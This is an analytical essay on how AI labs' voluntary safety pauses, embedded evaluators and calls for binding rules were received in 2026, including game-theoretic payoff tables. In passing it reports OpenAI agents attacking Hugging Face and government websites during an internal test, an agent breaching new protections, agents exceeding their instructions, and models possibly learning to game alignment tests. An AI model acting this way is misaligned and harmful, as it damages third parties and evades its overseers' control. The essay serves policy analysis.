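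OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September and said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at the company, wrote that it had stopped all inference for its most capable models until it had hardened its systems further. Inference means running a model, in training or otherwise, so Carroll's wording describes a broader halt than the two weeks without reinforcement learning.

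OpenAI said it would resume once it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming. This condition is clearer than the one in August, because a particular hole in a network is easier to check than a model's alignment. But OpenAI would again decide for itself whether the condition was met, and it set no date for resuming.

Kahn reports no demand for a law alongside the second pause. But by then it was harder to say that OpenAI wanted nothing from anyone, because Altman had backed Amodei's essay two weeks earlier and had addressed the UN Security Council that same week. A critic could reasonably treat the pause and the company's politics as parts of one campaign, even though OpenAI announced them separately. So a lab that wants the full protection of asking for nothing has to keep asking for nothing for quite a while.

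### How people received the pauses

Some people who follow AI safety welcomed OpenAI's pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He added that more of its researchers would leave without a pause, which gives the company a selfish reason to do the right thing. Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

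*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collected less favorable reactions. Some internet users thought the pause was just fashionable marketing. One wondered whether labs would start using safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly. Others complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the promised testing had happened. The article also noted that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion.

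The September pause met a similar reaction in Russia. Experts interviewed by the radio station Business FM doubted that OpenAI was willing to give its competitors time and thought publicity might be part of the reason, according to BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*.

None of this coverage accuses OpenAI of pausing to win protective rules. Someone may still have made that accusation, since the coverage is only a handful of news reports and people tend to make such accusations on social media first. The closest is an argument by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) set his argument beside OpenAI's slowdown, but the argument doesn't address why OpenAI slowed down.

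On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) ran an article about Sacks accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Sacks was criticising Anthropic, which had asked for rules, rather than OpenAI, which had paused. That fits the case for asking nothing of rivals, but Sacks was already quarrelling with Anthropic and might have made the same accusation in any other week.

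A pause is good evidence of real concern only if the company loses more from it than it gains. A company that doesn't believe in the danger at all will still pause if the good publicity is worth more to it than the lost time. Most of the cynical readings of OpenAI's pause amount to saying that the company didn't lose more than it gained. People who call the pause marketing think the gain was large, while those who suspect a failed training run think the loss was small because OpenAI had little worth continuing.

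OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", but outsiders can't easily measure either. Experts told Fortune that the computation for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter. The lost research time probably mattered more. Still, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) implies that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Altman had said in August that a new model was still coming soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

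OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and by late September it had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Even a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have paused for a couple of weeks rather than keep running the same systems with the same flaws. Both pauses are therefore weaker evidence about motive than a pause by a lab that nothing had forced to act.

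Judging from these two pauses, a lab that asks nothing of rivals does seem to avoid the suspicion that it wants a regulatory moat, but people accuse it of hype or public relations instead. OpenAI seems to have expected this. In July it took a misaligned internal model offline for a time to build new safeguards, and published a candid report about it. According to *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the company kept the report off its official account because it worried about seeming to promote itself.

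### Pausing in secret

A lab could also avoid the charge of staging a stunt by keeping its pause secret. But it would then get no credit, and no rival, regulator or customer would learn that there was anything to worry about.

For about three weeks, OpenAI's first pause was partly one that asked nothing of rivals. The company didn't announce the halt in reinforcement learning when it began. There were hints in August. Staff at the Black Hat security conference mentioned early in the month that testing had slowed, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that it was slowing the model's release. But a rival that wanted to match or exploit the pause would have had to guess its scope.

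A secret pause is also harder to believe in later, because outsiders have to accept the lab's account of when it stopped and why. If the lab announces the pause in advance, they have a chance to notice cheating, such as a new model that appears too soon. For these reasons, the case for pausing and asking nothing of rivals is stronger when the lab announces the pause and explains it in detail.

### Rivals that carry on

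The usual objection is that one lab's pause changes very little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American AI developers that the field might soon need to slow down but that no lab could risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two labs would both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

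Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, said OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while others didn't, and concluded that any pause had to be industry-wide, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He had some reason to worry, because four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

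How much a lab can achieve by pausing alone depends on the danger. If the worry is that OpenAI's agents will break out of its computers and attack somebody, OpenAI can prevent that by switching them off, whatever Anthropic does. Both of OpenAI's pauses answered a danger of this kind. If the worry is that some company will soon build a system nobody can control, one lab's pause may only change which company builds it. The pause might even make things worse if that lab was more careful than those that kept going.

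Pachocki took a position between the two. He wrote in early September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On this view, a lab that pauses alone sets an example, and other labs may follow because their staff and customers expect them to. That could work for pauses of a few weeks, but it's harder to see it working for a year, because labs that don't pause gain more the longer the pause lasts. Relatedly, Freedman said that the length and strength of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

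### What governments learn, and what they conclude

Another objection, that a government learns nothing from a lab that keeps quiet, is a good argument only against secret pauses. A lab that announces its pause can give officials useful information without asking for a law. OpenAI's August post, for example, described how the company isolates its test systems, how fast it tries to respond to an alert and roughly what the monitoring costs, all of which someone drafting a law could use.

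But OpenAI chose what to publish. Forlini noted on the day of the announcement that the company hadn't yet explained what it had asked the models to do before the attack, or whether it had known that they were attacking other companies. Without those details, it was difficult to judge whether the new protections were adequate. A lab that asks nothing of its rivals can still share a lot of information, but nobody can force it to, and the facts it would most like to leave out may be the ones a regulator needs.

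The remaining objection is that officials may take a voluntary pause as proof that they needn't act. Researchers have run experiments on whether voluntary action by companies weakens support for laws, but Sacks had already said in September that the top labs should make their own products safe and slow down if necessary, without needing the government to step in. A lab that pauses well without making demands makes that position easier to defend. Karpf, a critic of the labs, opposed the same idea, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

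OpenAI's experience supports both of them in part. The company stopped twice without a law requiring it to. It had also written the rule that required it to stop, and it was rewriting that rule in the same month, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, needed updating for more capable models, which is plausible. But a commitment doesn't constrain a company much if the company can revise it just as it starts to bind.

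The second pause makes it harder to argue that voluntary action is enough. On 14 September Sacks said safety was the labs' own job. Six days later an agent got through the protections OpenAI had spent the summer building. OpenAI reported the failure itself, giving supporters of binding rules a better argument than its successful pause had given their opponents.

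## The case for a narrow request such as independent testing

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to end each of its pauses, and nobody outside the company could check its judgment. A lab can address this by letting outsiders test its models and asking that its rivals do the same.

When a lab announces that it has stopped training, people can rely on the announcement only as far as they trust the lab, but an evaluator with enough access can replace some of that trust with evidence. A rival that accepts the same testing gives up some staff time and privacy, but it can keep training and releasing models. The lab can also accept testing first, which shows everyone roughly how much time and privacy it takes and makes it harder to argue that the lab only wants to burden its competitors.

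Testing only finished models would not verify a pause, though. Suppose a lab announces a three-month pause and lets outsiders test its newest model at the end. They can measure what the model is able to do, but they can't tell from its score whether the lab trained it during those three months. To find out, they would need to see what the lab's computers were running and talk to the staff, which embedded evaluators could do.

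### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, began with embedded evaluators. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, roughly since the summer, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

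Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he announced no training pause, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have third parties confirm it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic had separately reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reactions to the essay therefore show how people respond to a request for outside scrutiny, but not how they respond when a lab makes that request during a full pause.

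Under the first step, the evaluators at every frontier company would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Only the government requirement would bind rivals, and it is still a narrow request because a company that let evaluators in could keep building models.

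The second step was much broader. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made this difficult. Such a limit would stop a rival from doing something it wanted to do. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, in practice mostly China. Amodei said the steps needn't happen strictly in order, so someone could consistently support the evaluators and oppose everything else.

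### What the evaluators can see and report

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to six evaluators from METR. The company can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The evaluators get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

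Anthropic can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories that Anthropic defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained.

It is less clear who should pay for the testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires independence, which rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But a month earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding such work, and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

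Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Unlike METR, a nonprofit, Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Readers could reasonably ask how independent Accenture can be of Anthropic when the two are making such a large joint investment.

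METR also has little protection if Anthropic wants it to leave. Anthropic invited the evaluators voluntarily, and no federal law requires it to keep them. The embarrassment of removing them might deter the company somewhat, but probably not much in a crisis, when the evaluators would matter most. The law Amodei proposed in November would at least require the company to host some evaluator.

### What METR has published since

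The first results, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. So Anthropic did let an outsider publicly disagree with it about something important.

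The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

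An earlier Anthropic report, which METR (2026) reviewed in March, had only five redactions, and METR thought that disclosing them would have done the company some harm without teaching the public much. The terms of the November assessment also seem to differ from the ones Anthropic described in October. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information, which is much broader than a few predefined categories. Perhaps the assessment came under a separate agreement.

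METR could still verify a pause despite redactions on this scale. It could report that it had checked and that Anthropic had stopped, without describing the training run. But the public would then be trusting METR instead of Anthropic, and would see little of the evidence.

Verifying that a model is safe is much harder than verifying that a lab has stopped training it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Cotra had warned in September that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that somebody could cleanly check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to do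 well on such tests. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### The critics and the referee

Karpf thinks Amodei's suggestions sound appealing in the abstract but in practice "all benefit Anthropic", and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. In his view, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does.

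Karpf objects more specifically that monitoring doesn't work unless the state enforces it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that banks take them seriously because they fear enormous fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, he says, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators do get comparable salaries, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He expects the evaluators' relationship with the company to resemble the one that Arthur Andersen, the auditor, had with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

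The Enron example only partly supports him. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, so a legal requirement alone didn't prevent the failure. Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen, which looks like the more relevant problem. Anthropic had proposed a remedy in an earlier framework for legislation, which The Decoder described. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient auditor. Anthropic's voluntary arrangement is weaker because Anthropic chose METR and Accenture itself.

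In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, focusing mainly on its independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some lab staff are also based. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that the whole idea "looks like an attempt to evade oversight".

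Gyges suspects Anthropic of wanting a weak check on itself, which is nearly the opposite of the moat accusation that it wants to place a heavy burden on its competitors. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in November is weak evidence against the charge that it isn't independent. It doesn't answer the other two complaints, since six people is a small team and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

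Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, accuses Anthropic of repeatedly releasing the most capable model it can, publishing a report on how dangerous such models are, demanding rules and auditors that only a handful of labs can afford, and calling this prudence. Trent accepts that dangerous agents are a real security problem. Trent directs most of the scorn at the second step of Anthropic's plan, calling it "a cartel with a chaplain", and criticizes the evaluators inside Anthropic only lightly, because they are the one part of the plan that needs no permission "from competitors or Beijing".

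Trent is more hostile to audits that the law would impose on everyone, making the familiar argument that they favour large companies. Trent says that a $100 million training run is negligible for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. However, the $100 million is the cost of training a model, which the start-up would have to pay with or without an audit.

Trent's essay makes a better point about Anthropic's own safety policy. In February the company removed its commitment to a hard pause, arguing that less careful labs would take the lead if it slowed down alone. That reasoning may well be right, but a company that has dropped one voluntary commitment could drop another, including the one to host evaluators.

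### Gold's law on open weights

Gold would rather have a law that makes companies publish the weights of their public models. Gold thinks embedded evaluators, compute thresholds and antitrust exemptions all end in regulatory capture, because only the frontier labs understand the technical details well enough to help write the rules. Every incident then leads to a new rule, nobody ever removes one, and only large companies can keep up.

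Gold's letter doesn't explain in detail how compulsory open weights would slow frontier development, but the mechanism is presumably financial. If anyone can download a model and sell access to it, its developer can't charge much more than the cost of running it. The developer then struggles to recover the cost of training and has less money and less reason to train the next model.

Gold chose to write to Amodei because Amodei had a record of giving things up. He left OpenAI, supported export controls that shrink Anthropic's market, and made the company a public benefit corporation, which can legally put its mission ahead of profit.

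Gold's claim that the law has "nothing in it to game or dodge" seems wrong, because it wouldn't cover internal or research models. A lab could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop the next one, which is what Amodei worries about most. Embedded evaluators would at least see that happening. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so publishing the weights of finished products wouldn't have stopped them.

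The law isn't a narrow request either, since it would force many companies to change their whole business. It would hardly affect companies that already publish their weights. If one of those companies asked for the law, critics could accuse it of trying to hurt its closed competitors.

### Whether a narrow request avoids suspicion

Anthropic's narrow request still drew suspicion in September. Karpf and Gold both said embedded evaluators would help Anthropic, even though the company had volunteered to go first. But Amodei had proposed the evaluators in the same essay as limits on progress and coordination between competitors, so it's hard to say whether the request would have drawn the same suspicion on its own.

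The October announcement is a somewhat cleaner test, because Anthropic was mainly describing what it had done itself. Сизов presented it as a response to a series of incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and didn't raise the question of a moat. Solaiman's reservations were about whether the evaluations would be good, though she had some reason to be constructive because Hugging Face was also in early talks to become an evaluator. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that people mostly ask whether the scrutiny is real when a lab accepts it only for itself, and that the moat accusation seems to come when the lab wants the law to impose it on everyone else.

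Rivals didn't find the request very threatening. OpenAI matched the commitment to evaluators on the day the essay came out, according to press coverage that Gold cites. But OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack, which gave it an unusually strong reason to welcome outside evaluators.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. The companies promised four layers of oversight for their most advanced models, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

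Anthropic describes the external part as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is less demanding than what Amodei had asked for. An auditor who visited occasionally and read the documents provided might satisfy the pledge without having anything like an employee's access.

The accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the accord left open the possibility of later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

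A lab that asks for testing therefore has to choose between two complaints. People like Karpf will call voluntary testing toothless, because a company can ignore the findings or send the evaluators home, while people like Gold and Trent will call compulsory testing a barrier that protects the companies already at the top. A law could reduce both problems by having someone other than the lab assign the evaluators and covering only the largest developers. It still wouldn't satisfy Gold, who objects to the labs having any part in writing the rules.

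Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, the six signatories would already have had time to set up their audits and controls, while a company that hadn't signed would have to start from scratch.

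## The case for pausing and calling for binding rules together

The companies that signed the White House accord can each decide how seriously to take it. A lab that expects such promises to fail can pause some of its own work and, in the same announcement, ask for a law that would restrict its rivals too. This is a paired pause, and the clearest example so far is the one Anthropic announced in November 2026.

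The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Several companies can build dangerous models, so one company's restraint leaves much of the danger in place.
2. Each company may be willing to slow down, but only if it expects the others to do the same.
3. No company can be sure of the others, because promises are easy to break and hard to check.
4. A law with inspections and penalties can make each company confident that the others will slow down.
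5. A lab that has already slowed down has a better claim to ask for such a law than one that hasn't.

Amodei relies on most of this argument. He wrote that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals were completely safe, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public, as Stanton reported. That is true of a system nobody can control, but less true of escaped agents like OpenAI's.

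Amodei also thinks a good example can spread without a law. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This probably works well for practices that are fairly easy to copy. It should work less well for slowing down, because a company that ignores the example gains more as more of its rivals follow it. Amodei also says the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but a lab that pauses alone gives up part of its lead.

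### When a law changes the outcome

A table with invented numbers can show what a law adds. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. Each number is how good a lab thinks the result is for itself, counting both profit and danger. Lab A's number comes first.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| Lab A races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

In August, people saw the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two labs, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows, A gets 8 by slowing and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 4 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by slowing.

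Now suppose a law imposes a penalty worth 5 on any lab that races:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 8, 8 | 1, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 1 | −1, −1 |

Slowing is now better for A whatever B does, and both labs get 8. Any expected penalty above 3 would have this effect, where the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A fine of 10 is enough if inspectors catch half of all violations, but if they catch one in ten, the expected penalty is only 1 and both labs keep racing. A binding rule therefore needs something like embedded evaluators to work.

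The labs may be less tempted to race than this. Suppose a lab that races alone gets 7 instead of 10, perhaps because it is frightened of what it might build. Then A would rather slow down if B does, and it races only because it fears that B will race. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that B will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Here the law only has to make each lab confident enough that the other will slow down, and a voluntary agreement with good inspections might do that just as well.

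If both labs thought the danger was small, they might rate racing together at 9. A law could still force them to slow down, but each would think it had lost by it. That is one reason to take some notice when labs ask for such a law, though not a very strong one, because the table also describes a cartel. Two airlines might both earn more if each flew fewer planes, but each would be tempted to add flights. A law limiting flights would solve their problem at the passengers' expense. The labs might prefer slowing down together because it reduces danger or because it reduces competition. The numbers would look the same in either case, so the assurance argument can't refute the moat accusation by itself.

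RogerDearnaley made a more specific version of the argument in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. Suppose a lab thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Even a lab that finds a 20% chance of disaster appalling then has reason not to stop alone. If a law slowed everyone and raised the chance of things going well to, say, 90%, the lab would prefer the law to either building quickly or stopping alone.

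This reasoning is weak because every lab can use it. If OpenAI also believes it would be the safer builder, both companies keep going, and at least one of them is wrong. A law could slow both without anyone having to decide which company is wrong.

### What Anthropic did, and what it asked for

Amodei's announcement of 30 November contained both actions and proposals, which some headlines conflated. Anthropic wanted the delay of at least six weeks mainly to better protect its next model's weights and improve the model's alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said the company had decided on the delay "recently".

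Most of the staff moving to safety work come from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the latest group of more than 100 includes several senior leaders from the teams that build Anthropic's models. According to Constantin, the company also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

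Anthropic waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without people guiding or understanding the process.

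The proposals are five principles for a federal law. Anthropic has done something by itself that corresponds to each:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports whose contents it chooses |
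| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with government power to block training or release | Held back general releases until its misuse detection improves, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Let in six evaluators from METR |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A wait of 14 days |
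| Pacing the frontier | Blocks on models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks |

Anthropic can reverse anything in the right-hand column whenever it likes, and nothing in the middle column exists yet. The entries in the last row are also quite different, since a delay to one training run ends after a few weeks, while a threshold would apply to every later model.

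The pause doesn't depend on the law either. Amodei tied the restart only to Anthropic's own progress on safety, and he didn't offer to extend the pause if Congress acted or threaten to end it if Congress didn't. Someone following the assurance argument might instead have made a conditional offer, such as a promise to wait 60 days once the other leading labs agreed to do the same.

### How much the pause cost

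If a lab has already given something up, critics can't easily say that it wants only others to make sacrifices. Altman was open to that charge in 2023, because OpenAI was still selling GPT-4 while he asked for licences, and Amodei was open to it in September. In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf complains that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November and announced the pause 11 days later.

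Customers lost almost nothing, since every current Claude model stayed on sale, including two that Anthropic had released on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". OpenAI had lost several weeks that autumn to its own safety problems, so Anthropic may have fallen behind its closest rival by less than six weeks.

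On the other hand, six weeks is a long time if Anthropic's lead is short. The day before the announcement, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, predicted that the company would end up with less than a month of lead to use for a pause. CA23 was criticising what looked like a plan to race to the most capable AI that Anthropic could control and then stop to do alignment research. If the prediction is right, no lab can pause alone for long without losing the lead that makes the pause useful, which favours a law.

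Moving the staff may have set the lab back more than delaying the training run. The run can go ahead unchanged in January, but the teams that make models more capable will be without more than 100 experienced people. RogerDearnaley gave this as a reason to see the announcement as more than a delay.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tried to work out how much the various measures would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI may automate its own development. The median estimates were:

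| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week pretraining delay pushed dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

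The six-week delay is estimated to matter less than the 14-day waiting period, presumably because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which the delayed run can then use. A waiting period slows the research itself each time there is a new model. The estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities.

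If Lifland is even roughly right, the delay made the headlines but did less to reduce the danger than anything else in the announcement. That strengthens the case for a law, because a legally required wait would achieve perhaps twenty times as much. It also makes Anthropic's sacrifice look less impressive. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and proposed at least 60 for everyone. A lab that would accept a long wait only if its rivals did too would do this, but so would a lab that wanted to look responsible without giving up much.

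### What rivals and safety advocates made of it

Leaders of rival labs expressed support for common rules. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits the same day that would require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that there was "no path forward without regulation". But VandeHei and Allen, who collected these statements, don't mention any company matching Anthropic's delay. Only a day earlier, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The labs seemed more willing to support a common limit than to slow down first, as the assurance argument predicts.

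In November OpenAI's Pachocki had also suggested a voluntary approach. He published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training, and suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. For example, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a lab could presumably stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable.

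Published measurements like these would help more in an assurance game, where each lab mainly needs to know what the others are doing, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that knew its rival was slowing down would have even more reason to race. It's hard to say which game the labs are in, and the answer may well differ between labs and change as the prize gets closer.

On LessWrong, the two comments with the most votes disagreed. RogerDearnaley considered Anthropic's position rational and its actions costly, while another reader asked whether the delay was real, a different suspicion from the moat accusation. A third commenter thought the statement was worth celebrating in any case, because it was good for the head of the leading AI company to state his concerns openly.

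Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and supported the risk assessments, the testing, the evaluators and the government's power to block models. But Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, which Amodei usually puts at 6 to 12 months at most. An American law can't assure American labs that Chinese labs will slow down too. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights. These measures might lengthen the lead, but probably not by many years.

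Anthropic also had reasons to please this audience that had nothing to do with keeping out competitors. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In October, safety advocates had attacked a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). VandeHei and Allen note that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop training new models entirely. A pause might have helped to keep them.

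### Washington's reaction

Anthropic slowed down, which was a little of what Sacks had demanded in September, but he still called its plan regulatory capture. This fits his stated position, since he objected to the rules' fixed costs, which a pause doesn't change.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine *National Review*, found that the proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic. Some Republicans had been hostile for a while. In October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" before the share sale and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*. That is closer to an accusation of hype than of regulatory capture. After Amodei's September essay, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had said the industry's warnings were meeting "political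 intransigence", and Congress had still passed nothing when the second essay appeared.

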